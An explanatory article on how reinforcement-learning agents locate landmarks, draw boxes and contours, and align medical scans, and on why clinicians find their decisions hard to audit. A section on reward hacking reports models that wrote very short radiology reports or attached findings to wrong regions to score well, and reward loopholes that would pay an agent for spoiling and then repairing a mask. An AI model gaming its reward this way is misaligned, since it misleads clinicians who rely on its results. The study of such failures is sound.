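# Interpretability and clinician oversight of reinforcement-learning agents in medical image analysis

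## How a reinforcement-learning agent works on a medical image

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in each situation. Researchers in medical image analysis use it to build agents, which are programs that observe an image and their own current result, then choose the next change to that result. An agent may move a point through a brain scan towards an anatomical landmark, resize a box around a kidney, adjust the outline of a tumour, or shift one scan until it aligns with another. Surgeons and radiotherapy planners work from such landmarks, outlines and alignments, so an unnoticed error can affect a patient's treatment.

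Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrived at its result. An explanation of a decision is faithful if it describes what actually caused the decision, whether or not it looks plausible. A coloured overlay on the heart may satisfy a cardiologist but is unfaithful if the agent's move depended on the border of the scan. An audit examines how the system reached a result and can reveal an error or an unsound strategy. Clinician oversight is a clinician's practical power to understand, correct, reject or stop the system's work. Oversight can exist with very little interpretability. For example, a radiologist can delete a bad outline without knowing why the agent drew it.

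### A search for one landmark

*Reinforcement learning in medical image analysis* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traces the standard design for landmark agents to 2016 work by Ghesu and colleagues. *Multiple Landmark Detection using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vlontzos, Alansary and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version, in which an agent occupies one point in a three-dimensional scan. Its state, or what it observes at one step, is a cube of 45 × 45 × 45 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) around that point, and the network also receives the cubes from the preceding steps. The agent has six possible actions, a step in either direction along each of three axes. After every action in training, the software computes a reward equal to the reduction in straight-line distance to the landmark, whose true position an expert has marked. The policy is the learned rule that maps a state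 to an action. The trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the starting point to the final position.

Suppose the landmark lies 3 voxels away on a line, and the agent can only step towards it or away from it. A step towards it earns 1 and a step away earns −1. The discount factor, here 0.9, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. The episode ends when the agent reaches the landmark. Three steps towards it therefore give a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. This is the Q-value of stepping towards the landmark, which is the total discounted reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

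Stepping away gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent 4 voxels from the target. Four good steps from there have a discounted value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 3.439. Because they start one step late, they add 0.9 × 3.439, or about 3.10, so the Q-value of stepping away is about 2.10. This is well above zero because the agent can undo the error. The policy chooses the step toward the target, which has a higher Q-value of 2.71.

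The detour is worth less only because of the discount. Without it, both routes would be worth exactly 3, since the rewards along any route add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. The best available Q-value is 1 at one voxel from the target, 1.9 at two voxels and 2.71 at three, and it keeps rising towards 10 as the distance grows. A high Q-value in this set-up therefore means that the agent is still far from the target, and it would be misleading to read it as the agent's confidence in its position. The gap in Q-value between the right and wrong moves narrows near the target, from 0.61 at three voxels to 0.29 at one, so a smaller error in the estimates can send the agent the wrong way.

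An agent does not start out with these values. In deep Q-learning, the method that Vlontzos and colleagues used, a neural network takes in the state and outputs one Q-value for each action. Training exploits a relation that correct Q-values must satisfy:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the state, a the action, r the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the network currently outputs 1.5 for stepping towards the landmark from three voxels away, and 1.9 for the best action at two voxels. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, so the training program adjusts the network to output a value higher than 1.5 for that step. The program computes the right-hand side with an older, frozen copy of the network, because otherwise the target would shift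 with every adjustment. During training, the agent also makes a random move every few steps, which exposes it to positions that its current policy would never visit.

Vlontzos and colleagues trained agents on 728 brain MRI scans and tested them on 104. A pair of agents that shared part of their network ended on average 0.93 mm from the anterior commissure, a small bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. An agent trained alone ended on average 2.46 mm away. At the apex of the heart, the paired agents' average error was 3.96 mm, smaller than the 5.79 mm reported for disagreement between human observers. But the standard deviation was 5.07 mm, larger than the average, so some searches must have ended far from the target.

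### Boxes, contours and alignments

An agent locating a landmark only has to move, because a landmark is a point. An agent enclosing an organ in a box must also change the box's size and shape. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Organ Localization in CT* (Navarro, Sekuboyina and colleagues, 2020) has eleven actions: six that shift the box, two that enlarge or shrink it, and three that make it thinner, flatter or taller. Each action changes the box by a tenth of its current size. The state consists of the voxels inside the box and the agent's recent states. The reward depends on intersection over union, which is the volume shared by the agent's box and the expert's box divided by the total volume the two boxes cover. The agent receives +1 if an action increases this ratio and −1 if the action decreases it.

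The reward ignores the size of the improvement. Caicedo and Lazebnik (2015), in *Active Object Localization with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had introduced it for finding objects in ordinary images, on the grounds that the raw differences in overlap were too small to separate good actions from bad ones. The drawback is that a slight improvement earns as much as a large one.

Some box agents also have an action that ends the search. Hu and colleagues describe one that looks for breast lesions in MRI with nine actions: six shifts, two changes of scale and a stop. Stopping needs its own reward because it doesn't move the box and so can't change the overlap. Caicedo and Lazebnik based that reward on whether the overlap had passed a threshold.

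Navarro and colleagues trained a separate agent for each organ on 70 CT scans and tested the agents on 20. The average overlap was 0.80 for the liver and 0.32 for the pancreas, where the walls of the box were off by 12 mm on average. They attribute the weaker results on smaller organs to the fixed step size. If they are right, part of the error comes from the set of permitted actions, which was fixed before training.

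A box only roughly describes an organ, and many clinical uses need the outline. In *MARL-MambaContour*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) treat each point on the outline as an agent. A detector first draws a box around the organ, then the software trims the box to an octagon and places 128 points along its edge. Each point's state consists of its coordinates, features of the image around it and the positions of its neighbours. Its action is a shift in any direction, up to a maximum length, and all the points move simultaneously for five rounds.

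Each point can move in any direction and by any distance, so there is no finite list of actions to score. The policy network instead outputs a bell curve of probabilities over each point's possible shifts, and the system draws a shift from that curve. Two other networks, used only to train the policy, estimate Q-values. Training also gives a bonus for randomness so that the points do not settle too early. The bonus shrinks when the outline becomes ragged.

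The reward has four parts:

- the overlap between the detector's starting box and the expert's mask (a mask marks which pixels belong to a structure)
- the change in intersection over union between the outlined region and that mask
- the change in a score for how well the two boundaries match
- a penalty for points that drift far from their neighbours.

Every point receives the same credit for a change in overlap, whether its own shift helped or not.

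The first part uses the Dice score, which is also the most familiar way to report segmentation results. It is twice the area that two masks share, divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Two masks of 100 pixels each that share 80 pixels have a Dice score of 0.80 and an intersection over union of 80/120, or 0.67. The Dice score doesn't depend on where the errors are, so missing a strip of tumour beside a nerve lowers it by the same amount as missing an equally large strip in harmless tissue. This is one reason *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025), a survey, warns that rewards based on overlap may fail to capture clinical priorities.

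Zhang and colleagues report an average Dice score of 0.936 for their contour agents on abdominal CT, against 0.926 for the best of the networks that segment in one pass. The same network scored slightly higher than the agents on endoscopic images, 0.767 to 0.763. The contour agents generally led more clearly on the boundary score. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, Zhang and colleagues also tested a system that learned the target positions of the points directly, which scored 0.900 on the abdominal scans. In another test on the same scans, they removed the adaptive randomness bonus and a mechanism for passing information along the outline from the reinforcement-learning version, and it scored 0.873, lower than the direct system. These two additions seem to account for much of the gain.

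The design's closed outline cannot easily represent a structure that has a hole or is in several pieces, and it also works poorly for very small objects. If the detector misses an organ, the points never start moving.

In registration, the agent moves one image to align it with another, so that the same anatomy lies at the same coordinates in both. *An Artificial Agent for Robust Image Registration* (Liao, Miao and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that aligns an ordinary CT scan with a cone-beam CT, a lower-quality scan of the same patient. The state is the current alignment, which the agent observes as one image subtracted from the other. Each of the twelve actions shifts the image 1 mm along one of three axes or rotates it 1° about one of them, in either direction. The reward is the drop in distance to the true alignment, with a millimetre and a degree counted equally. If the alignment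 is off by 3 mm along one axis and 4° about another, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Correcting one degree reduces the distance to 4.24 and gives a reward of 0.76, while correcting one millimetre reduces it to 4.47 and gives a reward of 0.53.

A full search by trial and error was impractical. Liao and colleagues estimated that storing the agent's past experience with three-dimensional images would take about 2 terabytes of memory. They instead used a method they call a supervised greedy path. Because the true alignment is available in training, the software can work out which of the twelve actions brings the images closest together, assume that the agent keeps taking the best action from there on, and calculate the Q-values directly. The network then learns to predict these twelve Q-values from the difference image. The agent therefore uses the states, actions and Q-values of reinforcement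 learning but does not learn by trial and error. In a two-dimensional comparison, the supervised version did significantly better than the trial-and-error version after the same number of training steps.

They also added a bonus of 10 for reaching the correct alignment. With a discount of 0.9, any bonus above 9 reverses the odd pattern in the landmark example, so the best Q-value falls with distance from the target. With a bonus of 10, it is 11 at one step, 10.9 at two steps and 10.81 at three. The relationship between Q-value and closeness depends on design choices such as this bonus, so nobody can judge closeness from the Q-value alone.

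For the spine, the agent takes 200 steps on a coarse version of the images and 100 more on a detailed crop. Liao and colleagues center the crop on the voxels that most influenced the first network, "presumably corresponding to the spine". They counted a spine alignment as a success if the average error at marked points was at most 10 mm. The agent succeeded in 92% of cases and five human users in 70%. For the heart, with a different measure and a looser limit, the agent succeeded in 100% of cases and the users in 96%. However, the users had a lower median error on the spine, 1.6 mm against 2.5 mm for the agent. Liao and colleagues observed that the agent always settled on one position, "correct or wrong".

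### Segmentation in one pass

Most segmentation networks, including the common U-Net type, classify every pixel of the image at once, for instance as organ or background, instead of taking a series of actions. In training, the software compares the whole mask with the expert's mask and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A clinician who doubts the result can examine the image and the finished mask, while an agent also leaves a series of intermediate results. The agent needs more computation to produce them because it runs a network at every step, which means 300 runs for the spine alignment above.

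Working in steps does not require reinforcement learning either. *A thorough review on Deep Learning approaches to 2D-to-3D Registration* (Borghesi, van Beurden and colleagues, 2026) covers 41 studies that used deep learning to align flat images, such as X-rays or ultrasound frames, with three-dimensional scans. In 23 studies, the network computes the alignment in one pass, often within milliseconds, but such networks tend to perform poorly when the two images start far apart. The methods in the other 18 refine the alignment in repeated steps. Only one of the 41 studies used reinforcement learning, for an agent that aligns camera images of the liver with a CT scan and also learns when to stop.

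Agents of this kind are thus a small minority, at least in this branch of registration. *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Imaging* counts more than 100 studies across all of medical imaging, from a search covering January 2019 to July 2025. That total includes classification and radiation dose planning, so the number of agents that adjust a point, box, outline or alignment is lower. New ones still appear. *Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) deals with scans whose annotations contain errors, and *Interactive Whole Slide Images for RL-based Tumour Segmentation* (2026) deals with digitised microscope slides. Other recent work, such as *CORE-Seg* (2026), uses reinforcement learning to train models that reason about the image in words.

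### Where the reward comes from

All the rewards described so far depend on someone supplying the right answer. Expert clinicians marked the landmarks for Vlontzos and colleagues. For the registration agent, experts marked points on the spine and outlined the heart, a program used those marks to align the scans, and people inspected the alignments and corrected them where necessary. Hu and colleagues list as an advantage of reinforcement learning that it does not inherit bias from human labels. This is hard to reconcile with the landmark reward in the same review, which is computed from the distance to an annotated point. If the annotator habitually places the point 2 mm too far forward, the agent is rewarded for doing the same.

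Their other claim, that reinforcement learning needs less annotation, is better supported. One annotated scan can supply rewards for many starting points and routes. Liao and colleagues turned 82 pairs of spine scans into more than 5 million training examples by displacing and deforming them. Navarro and colleagues retrained their box agents on only 7 scans and still got usable boxes for some organs, although the average error for the liver rose from 2.4 to 6.2 mm.

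A new patient's scan has no annotation, because supplying one is the agent's job, so the software cannot compute a reward. It has only the trained network's Q-values or action probabilities, which are predictions based on other people's scans. The agent in the worked example cannot measure that it is 3 voxels from the landmark, so the software cannot tell the clinician. The search also needs a different stopping rule. In training, Vlontzos and colleagues ended the search when the agent came within 1 mm of the marked landmark, which the software cannot check on an unmarked scan.

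The agent also cannot keep learning by trial and error in the clinic. Elmekki, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comprehensive review of reinforcement learning for medical ultrasound imaging* that an agent makes many mistakes while it explores, which is not tolerable when it controls an ultrasound examination of a real person. They recommend simulators and previously collected data. An agent that only moves a point around a stored scan could explore without hurting anyone, but it would still have no reward to learn from.

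Registration partly avoids the need for an expert, because software can measure how well two images match for any patient. Borghesi and colleagues describe networks trained on such a measure alone, but caution that the measure can have several peaks and that a close match does not guarantee that the anatomy lines up. In the spine, for example, neighbouring vertebrae look so alike that a scan shifted by exactly one vertebra can still match well, and Liao and colleagues note that the mistake is barely noticeable in the overlaid images.

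## Why the agents' decisions are hard to audit

Software can save an agent's entire run, including every intermediate box, mask or alignment and the action that followed it. Reviewers often learn little from checking this record, partly because of how the agents learn and partly because of how many actions they take.

### The reward leaves the route almost free

Many agents earn a reward for improving on their previous result. *Policy to Assist Iteratively Local Segmentation* (Wu, Saeed and colleagues, 2025) describes one for prostate MRI. At each step, the agent picks a portion of the scan and a type of image, and a separate network outlines any cancer in that portion. The reward is the drop in loss from the old outline to the new one, where the loss measures how badly an outline fits the expert's, for example as 1 minus the Dice score.

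Let L₀ be the loss of the starting mask, L₁ the loss after one action and L_T the loss after the last of T actions. As in the landmark example, the undiscounted total depends only on the start and the end:

(L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (L_{T−1} − L_T) = L₀ − L_T

In the total reward, every loss between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. For example, a run with losses of 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30 would receive the same total reward, 0.30, as a run with losses of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30, even though the second run passes through a mask with a Dice score of 0.20, half that of the starting mask.

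Discounting makes the detour cost something. Zhou, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning in medical imaging*, call the discounted sum of an agent's rewards its return. With a discount factor of γ, collecting the terms for each mask gives:

L₀ − γ^(T−1) · L_T − (1 − γ) · (L₁ + γL₂ + … + γ^(T−2) · L_{T−1})

The intermediate masks now count, but with a weight of at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

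| Discount factor | Return of the steady route | Return of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.2985 | 0.295 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.05 |

With a discount factor close to 1, a reviewer who finds a very poor mask mid-run can't conclude that the agent malfunctioned, because training gave it almost no reason to avoid one. A lower factor discourages such detours but also teaches the agent to undervalue a move that makes the mask worse now and much better later. When Wu and colleagues tried factors of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 with one of their training methods, the average Dice score ranged only from 0.40 to 0.43, so a reviewer could not tell from accuracy alone how strongly training had discouraged detours.

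Some rewards do depend on the route. In *Robust Multimodal Image Registration using Deep Recurrent Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2020) trained an agent to align CT slices with MRI slices, penalizing it at every step by the remaining error. If the losses above were such errors, the total reward would be −0.75 for the steady route and −1.10 for the detour. In *MedSAM-Agent*, Liu, Bao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to place boxes and clicks for a segmentation tool. The model's reward includes three terms for the intermediate steps, and removing any one of them lowered the average Dice score from 0.794 to between 0.772 and 0.788.

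Such terms can also destabilize training, as a six-part reward did in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026). The model in that paper redraws a box around an object in an ordinary photograph several times, and the six-part reward included terms for improvement, regression and stagnation. The reward that worked was based on the overlap of the final box, plus a small bonus for valid formatting.

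None of these rewards depends on why the agent made a move. An agent may extend a mask because it has detected the edge of a tumour, or because tumours in the training scans were usually on that side. If the mask improves by the same amount, the reward is the same.

### Early actions change what the agent sees later

Elmekki and colleagues recommend reinforcement learning for tasks in which each decision depends on earlier actions and observations. The same dependence makes errors hard to trace, because the last few moves before a bad result may be sensible responses to a position the agent should never have reached. A reviewer who doubts a network that processes a scan in one pass can cover part of the scan and compare the new output with the original. But if the reviewer changes an agent's third action, the agent observes something different at the fourth step, so the rest of the saved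 run no longer applies and the agent has to run again from that point.

An agent's starting point is the first thing that can affect its result. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Agents for Anatomical Landmark Detection*, Alansary, Oktay and colleagues (2019) ran their agents from 19 starting points in every test scan. They found that an agent that starts in the air around the patient can fail to find the landmark. Their averages pool all the starting points, so they don't show how often this happened. The researchers suggest letting the agent take large steps at first, or running several agents from different places and taking the mean or median of their answers.

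Sun and colleagues measured the effect more directly by shifting, rotating and rescaling each of 120 test images in 64 random ways. One test used the same range of displacements as training, with shifts of up to 25 pixels and rotations of up to 30°. Another used a wider range, up to 30 pixels and 45°. The table gives the mean remaining error in pixels and the value that 90% of runs stayed below.

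| System | Displacements as in training | Larger displacements |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.39 (90%: 2.59) | 1.66 (90%: 3.17) |
| Elastix, a conventional registration program | 1.31 (90%: 2.46) | 2.33 (90%: 5.33) |
| Network that predicts the alignment in one pass | 4.59 (90%: 8.28) | 6.62 (90%: 13.12) |

The agent was less sensitive to a poor starting alignment than either alternative. These errors are distances from an alignment that Elastix computed from the full three-dimensional scans, which if anything favours Elastix. But averages can hide rare, large errors. A version of the agent with a different reward had a median error of 1.07 pixels on the larger displacements but a standard deviation of 8.00, so a few runs must have ended very far from the reference alignment. Sun and colleagues attribute this to stopping the search too early.

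An agent's design can limit how long an early mistake lasts. In *Promptable segmentation with region exploration enables minimal-effort expert-level prostate cancer delineation* (2026), the agent picks one voxel at each step, and the software grows a new mask outwards from it. The new mask replaces the old one, so a badly drawn region does not stay in the result. But the agent uses the current mask to pick the next voxel, so a bad mask can still lead to a bad choice.

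### More decisions than anyone can read

Wu and colleagues divide each scan into eight portions and offer three ways of viewing each, which gives the agent 24 possible actions. Over ten steps there are 24¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 6 × 10¹³. A reviewer can easily read one run of ten actions, but testing the policy is harder. A test on 100 patients, as in the study, covers 100 sequences if the agent runs once per patient. A trained agent would almost never produce most of the others, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones it might produce on an unusual scan.

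For other agents, even a single run has too many steps to read through. The contour agents described earlier make 640 moves per organ, moving each of 128 points five times. The landmark agents that Alansary and colleagues tested take at most a millisecond per step and finish in under a second, which is too fast for anyone to watch the search and intervene.

*Staged Voxel-Level Deep Reinforcement Learning for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* gives every voxel its own policy, as does IteR-MRL, a system that takes corrections from a clinician. A small image of 55 × 55 × 30 voxels then requires 90,750 choices per step. A reviewer who spent one second on each choice would need about 25 hours per step. Training maximises the average reward across all voxels, so an odd choice at one voxel barely affects the average and may not indicate a problem.

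Some actions have no readable meaning. *MorphSeek* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning to deformable registration, which bends an image instead of only shifting and rotating it. The action is an array of internal numbers, often tens of thousands, which another part of the network turns into a displacement for every voxel. No single number stands for something like "move the edge of the liver to the left", so a reviewer can only inspect the resulting deformation.

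### Different runs on the same scan

Some agents always take the action with the highest Q-value. Alansary and colleagues' landmark agents do this in testing, so the same starting point in the same scan should give the same run. Other agents sample each action from the policy's probabilities. Wu and colleagues tested their prostate agent this way, and Liu and colleagues also define their agent's actions as random draws.

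The probability of a particular run is the product of the probabilities of its actions, provided that the software carries out each action exactly. If an agent gives its preferred action a probability of 0.9 at every step, it follows its preferred route for ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. It therefore departs from that route in roughly two runs out of three. A reviewer can replay a run exactly if the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, was saved. But the reviewer has to run the agent many times to find out whether it could easily have produced a different mask.

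The registration agent of Sun and colleagues takes its most probable action at each step until the network predicts that the images are nearly aligned. The software then simulates 20 continuations of ten steps, each starting with a random action, and takes a weighted average of the alignments they reach. This look-ahead lowered the mean error from 1.66 to 1.39 pixels. But because the final alignment is an average, it may be one that no single run reached, which leaves a reviewer with no sequence of actions that leads to it.

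Memory causes a similar problem without any randomness. Sun and colleagues' network carries information from one step to the next, so the agent can return to the same alignment and choose a different action. Removing this memory raised the mean error from 1.39 to 2.61 pixels, and from 1.66 to 3.52 on the larger displacements. The memory is useful, but it means the current pair of images is not enough to explain the agent's choice, and an attribution map drawn on those images would leave out part of the cause.

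### Rewards that agents satisfy in unintended ways

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Alansary and colleagues warned in 2019 that agents "can easily overfit the specified reward". Clear cases in medical imaging from 2025 and 2026 come from models that learn from rewards and describe a scan in words. Some of these models also draw boxes, but none adjusts a box or contour step by step.

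*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several rewards for a model that writes radiology reports. One, RadGraph-F1, measures how well the clinical content of the model's report matches that of the reference report. Training on this reward improved only that score and led to very short reports, which the paper treats as a strong sign of reward hacking.

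In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning*, Musinguzi, Katumba and Mitra (2026) found two more cases. Their model draws boxes around regions of a chest X-ray, states a finding for each region and then writes the report. When the reward covered only the boxes, the model placed them well but repeated the same finding in different regions. When it covered only the findings, the model attached correct findings to the wrong regions. These two versions scored 20.7 and 20.3 on RadGraph-F1, below the 21.2 of a model trained with neither reward. To fix this, the researchers rewarded a finding only if its box had an intersection over union above 0.25 with the correct region, which raised the score to 23.7. With a threshold of 0.5 the score fell to 20.2, which they attribute to too few attempts earning a reward.

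A reviewer who examined only the boxes in this experiment would have approved of the model that repeated its findings. An average over many tasks can be just as misleading. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with an overlap reward raised a medical model's average intersection over union by 0.37 percentage points. On one task, which requires recognising a type of lesion or structure across very different images, the score fell by 4.55 points. The overlap reward does not measure whether the model has identified the right finding, which may explain the drop. However, a fall of 3 to 5 points in earlier experiments for the same paper came from a software error that had lowered the resolution of the images.

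Sometimes researchers look for an exploit and don't find one. The model in *MedForge* (2026) detects forged medical images and earns a reward for covering the forged area, with no penalty for an oversized box, so it could have drawn huge boxes. But on 20,000 correctly detected forgeries, its boxes fit better after reinforcement learning. The paper still recommends a penalty on size, because the reward could still be exploited this way.

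For agents that work step by step, the evidence consists mostly of loopholes in the reward formulas. One term in Liu and colleagues' reward adds up every increase in intersection over union and ignores the decreases. A mask that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 and then to 0.70 gets a bonus of 0.30, while one that falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and then rises to 0.70 gets 0.50. Their penalty for getting worse after the best mask applies to neither run, because both end with their best mask. Unless the total reaches its upper limit, the agent therefore gets a larger reward for spoiling the mask and repairing it than for improving it steadily. There is no sign that the agent learned to do this. Liu and colleagues first trained it on examples in which every step improved the mask, and most of its own steps did too in the two datasets they plot.

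An agent can also exploit the simple reward of +1 for an improvement and −1 for a deterioration. If the permitted actions let it improve a box slightly three times and then undo all three gains in one move, it earns +2 and can start again. The reward based on differences in loss prevents this because, without discounting, a loop back to the same mask earns exactly zero.

Sun and colleagues found a flaw in the reward used to train earlier alignment agents, which was based on the distance between the parameters of the current and the correct alignment. In those units, a scale error of 0.25 counts for less than a shift of one pixel, although it moves a point 80 pixels from the centre by 20 pixels. An agent could therefore score well with an image of the wrong size. Sun and colleagues instead based the reward on the average error at a set of matching points. In their tests, the two rewards led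 to similar accuracy for the agent with memory, but a simpler network without memory did not converge when trained on the old reward.

### Results that look right

A clinician can judge some results at a glance, such as whether a landmark lies on the right structure. A three-dimensional mask takes more work to check because a screen shows it one slice at a time. *SERA* (2026) describes a program that reviews finished masks, and its steps show what a careful check involves. The program selects slices, zooms in on suspicious areas, follows the tissue beyond a single plane and looks for missed structures outside the areas first flagged.

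Deformable registration is the hardest to judge. Fu, Lei and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning in Medical Image Registration*, call free-form deformation "ill-conditioned", meaning roughly that very different deformations can fit the same images almost equally well. If all the voxels in part of the liver are equally bright, the software could slide the tissue inside it by 5 mm without changing the deformed image, and the overlay on the clinician's screen would be equally convincing either way. A radiotherapy team that used an incorrect deformation to add up the doses from several sessions would assign some of the radiation to the wrong tissue.

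So far, this applies to only a few agents. Fu and colleagues list the type of movement for six registration agents, five of which only shift, rotate or rescale the image. Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly avoided using reinforcement learning for deformable registration because there are so many possible deformations, and they designed MorphSeek to get around this problem.

Landmark error is a common way to test a registration. Experts mark the same anatomical points in both images, and the software measures how far apart the points are after alignment. This would catch a spine registration that is off by one vertebra, if the experts labelled the vertebrae correctly. It does not measure alignment in the tissue between the points. Experts also tend to mark places that are easy to recognise, such as forks in blood vessels, which are easier for software to match too. The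 uniform part of the liver has no such places. A new patient's scan usually has no marked points, so the landmark error reported for a system usually comes from other patients' scans.

A deformation maps every point in one image to a position in the other, and software can check it for folds on any patient. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the volume around a point changes. A value of 1 means that the volume stays the same, and 0.5 means that it halves. A negative value means that the deformation folds the tissue over itself, which is physically impossible.

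The usual check calculates this value only at the grid points, and it can miss folds between them. Take five points in a row at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The deformation moves the middle point from 2 to 3.5 and leaves the others in place, so the middle point overtakes its neighbour. Between these two points the slope is (3 − 3.5)/1 = −0.5, which is a fold. The check estimates the slope at each point from the neighbours on either side:

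- at the second point, (3.5 − 0)/2 = 1.75
- at the middle point, (3 − 1)/2 = 1
- at the fourth point, (4 − 3.5)/2 = 0.25.

All three values are positive, so the check finds no fold. The estimate at the middle point doesn't use the position of the point that moved.

In *Certified folding-free deformable image registration*, Zhao, Zhou and Liao (2026) give a two-dimensional version of this example and a test that covers the whole space between grid points. When they applied the test to the output of nine established registration methods, it proved that every deformation from ANTs SyN, a widely used program, contained folds that the usual check had missed. It also found faulty cells in every deformation from four other methods. They also report that the public evaluation code for Learn2Reg, a registration competition, changes negative values to positive ones before counting the folds, so the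 count is always zero.

ANTs produced a median of ten faulty cells in brain scans with about seven million. So few cells would rarely affect the overall alignment, but they could spoil a local volume measurement. Zhang and colleagues' MorphSeek agent is penalized for voxels with a negative determinant. If the software computes the determinant only at grid points, the penalty does not discourage folds between them.

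Even a perfect fold check is weak evidence that the anatomy matches. If the software shifts a spine scan by exactly one vertebra, or doesn't move it at all, the Jacobian determinant is 1 everywhere and the scan passes. The registration method that Zhao and colleagues built around their test never produces a fold, but on one set of brain scans it aligned the labelled structures less well than ANTs.

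### When checking the final result is enough

One could argue that these difficulties matter little, because clinicians can look at an agent's final result, as they already do with segmentation networks that nobody can fully explain. The reward used in training supports this argument. If it hardly distinguishes a steady route from a detour, a strange route is weak evidence that the result is wrong.

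This is a good reply when the error would be visible in the result, the clinician has the time and knowledge to see it, and nobody acts on the result before the clinician checks it. Marking the anterior commissure in a brain scan for an expert to confirm meets all three conditions. So does drawing a box around a kidney, if the next person to use the box will notice when it leaves out part of the kidney. Reading the agent's moves would add little in these cases. The reply is weaker for a large three-dimensional mask, because a busy clinician may check only a few slices. It fails for deformable registration in uniform tissue, where correct and incorrect results can look identical.

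An agent's good results on past scans don't show whether it will work on the next one. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) studied language-model agents that answer questions with the help of tools. The agents learned to pick a tool from superficial cues in the question when those cues had matched the right tool often enough in training. The effect largely disappeared when the cues matched the right tool less than about 80% of the time. The experiments were artificial and used no medical images, but an imaging agent that learned a similar shortcut would produce good results until it met a scan where the shortcut failed.

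An agent's accuracy may reveal little about its strategy. The brain scans used by Alansary and colleagues shared a common alignment before the agents began searching, so each landmark lay only about 2 mm from its average position across patients. The best agents' average errors were also about 2 mm, so a program that always marked the average position, without looking at the scan, would have scored about the same. The agents can't have used exactly this strategy, because they don't receive their coordinates, but an auditor would have to know their design to rule it out.

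## What the recorded steps of an agent reveal

Some researchers regard the saved steps as an advantage over networks that produce a result in one pass, because software can replay the steps for a clinician to follow. Wu and colleagues list greater transparency among the possible benefits of their prostate agent. Stember and Shalu (2020) go further in *Deep reinforcement learning to detect brain lesions on MRI*, where they describe conventional networks as black boxes and write that "reward structures provide the rationale for why an algorithm makes certain predictions".

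### The reward as an explanation

Stember and Shalu's agent searches a single MRI slice for a glioblastoma, a malignant brain tumour. Eye-tracking equipment had recorded each point a radiologist looked at while reading the slice. The agent moves along these points one at a time, forwards or backwards, or stays where it is. The reward depends on the action and on whether the agent is inside the tumour.

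| Action | Inside the tumour | Outside the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | +2 | −4 |
| Move forwards | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Move backwards | +0.5 | −1.5 |

A radiologist can read this table without knowing anything about machine learning. Its rewards encourage the agent to keep moving until it reaches the tumour and then to stay there. A radiologist who disagreed with the emphasis could change the numbers, and Stember and Shalu reasonably count this as a way for clinicians to contribute to the design. After training on 70 slices, the agent finished inside the tumour in about 85% of 30 test slices. The rewards are the same for every scan, however, so they can't explain why the agent found one tumour and missed another.

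Replaying the steps doesn't fill this gap, because a neural network chooses each one. For comparison, Stember and Shalu trained a conventional network to predict the tumour's position directly. It had the same architecture as the agent's network except for the last layer, which output two coordinates instead of three Q-values. If nobody can tell why the conventional network outputs a certain position, it is probably no easier to tell why the agent's network gives "forwards" the highest Q-value.

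The conventional network found about 7% of the tumours, but the agent had an easier task because it could stop only at points where the radiologist had looked. Stember and Shalu assumed that at least one of those points lay in the tumour.

Stember and Shalu (2022), in *Reinforcement learning using Deep Q networks and Q learning accurately localizes brain tumors*, did not use the gaze points. Their new agent starts at the top left of a grid of 4 × 4 blocks and can stay, move down or move right. After training on 30 slices, it ended on a block that touched the tumour in 70% of 30 test slices. A conventional network, which had to place a point inside the tumour, succeeded in 11%. The paper again cites the reward structure as evidence that reinforcement learning gives insight into the algorithm.

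This agent is easy to replay because the grid allows only 69 different routes, not counting pauses. In one miss illustrated in the paper, the agent ended where it could no longer reach the tumour, because it can't move up or left. A reviewer can find the move that put the tumour out of reach and conclude that the agent needs more actions. However, the route doesn't help explain why the network gave that move a higher Q-value than the alternatives.

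### How a search ends

Landmark agents provide better evidence that a path can contain information missing from the final result. *An Artificial Agent for Anatomical Landmark Detection in Medical Images*, by Ghesu, Georgescu and colleagues, describes the 2016 agent on which many later designs build. In a two-dimensional image, the agent can move one pixel up, down, left or right, but it has no action for stopping. Once it reaches the landmark, it steps away and then back, so the software ends the search when the agent starts to alternate between two neighbouring positions.

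An agent can also start alternating in the wrong place, so Ghesu and colleagues check the highest Q-value at that point. They use the same reward and discount factor (0.9) as the worked example at the start. If the highest Q-value is below 1, the network predicts that the landmark is less than one pixel away, and they treat this as a high-confidence detection. When they ran trained agents on 100 heart images that did not contain the landmark, the agents alternated at points where the highest Q-value was above 4, which corresponds to a distance of about five pixels in the worked example.

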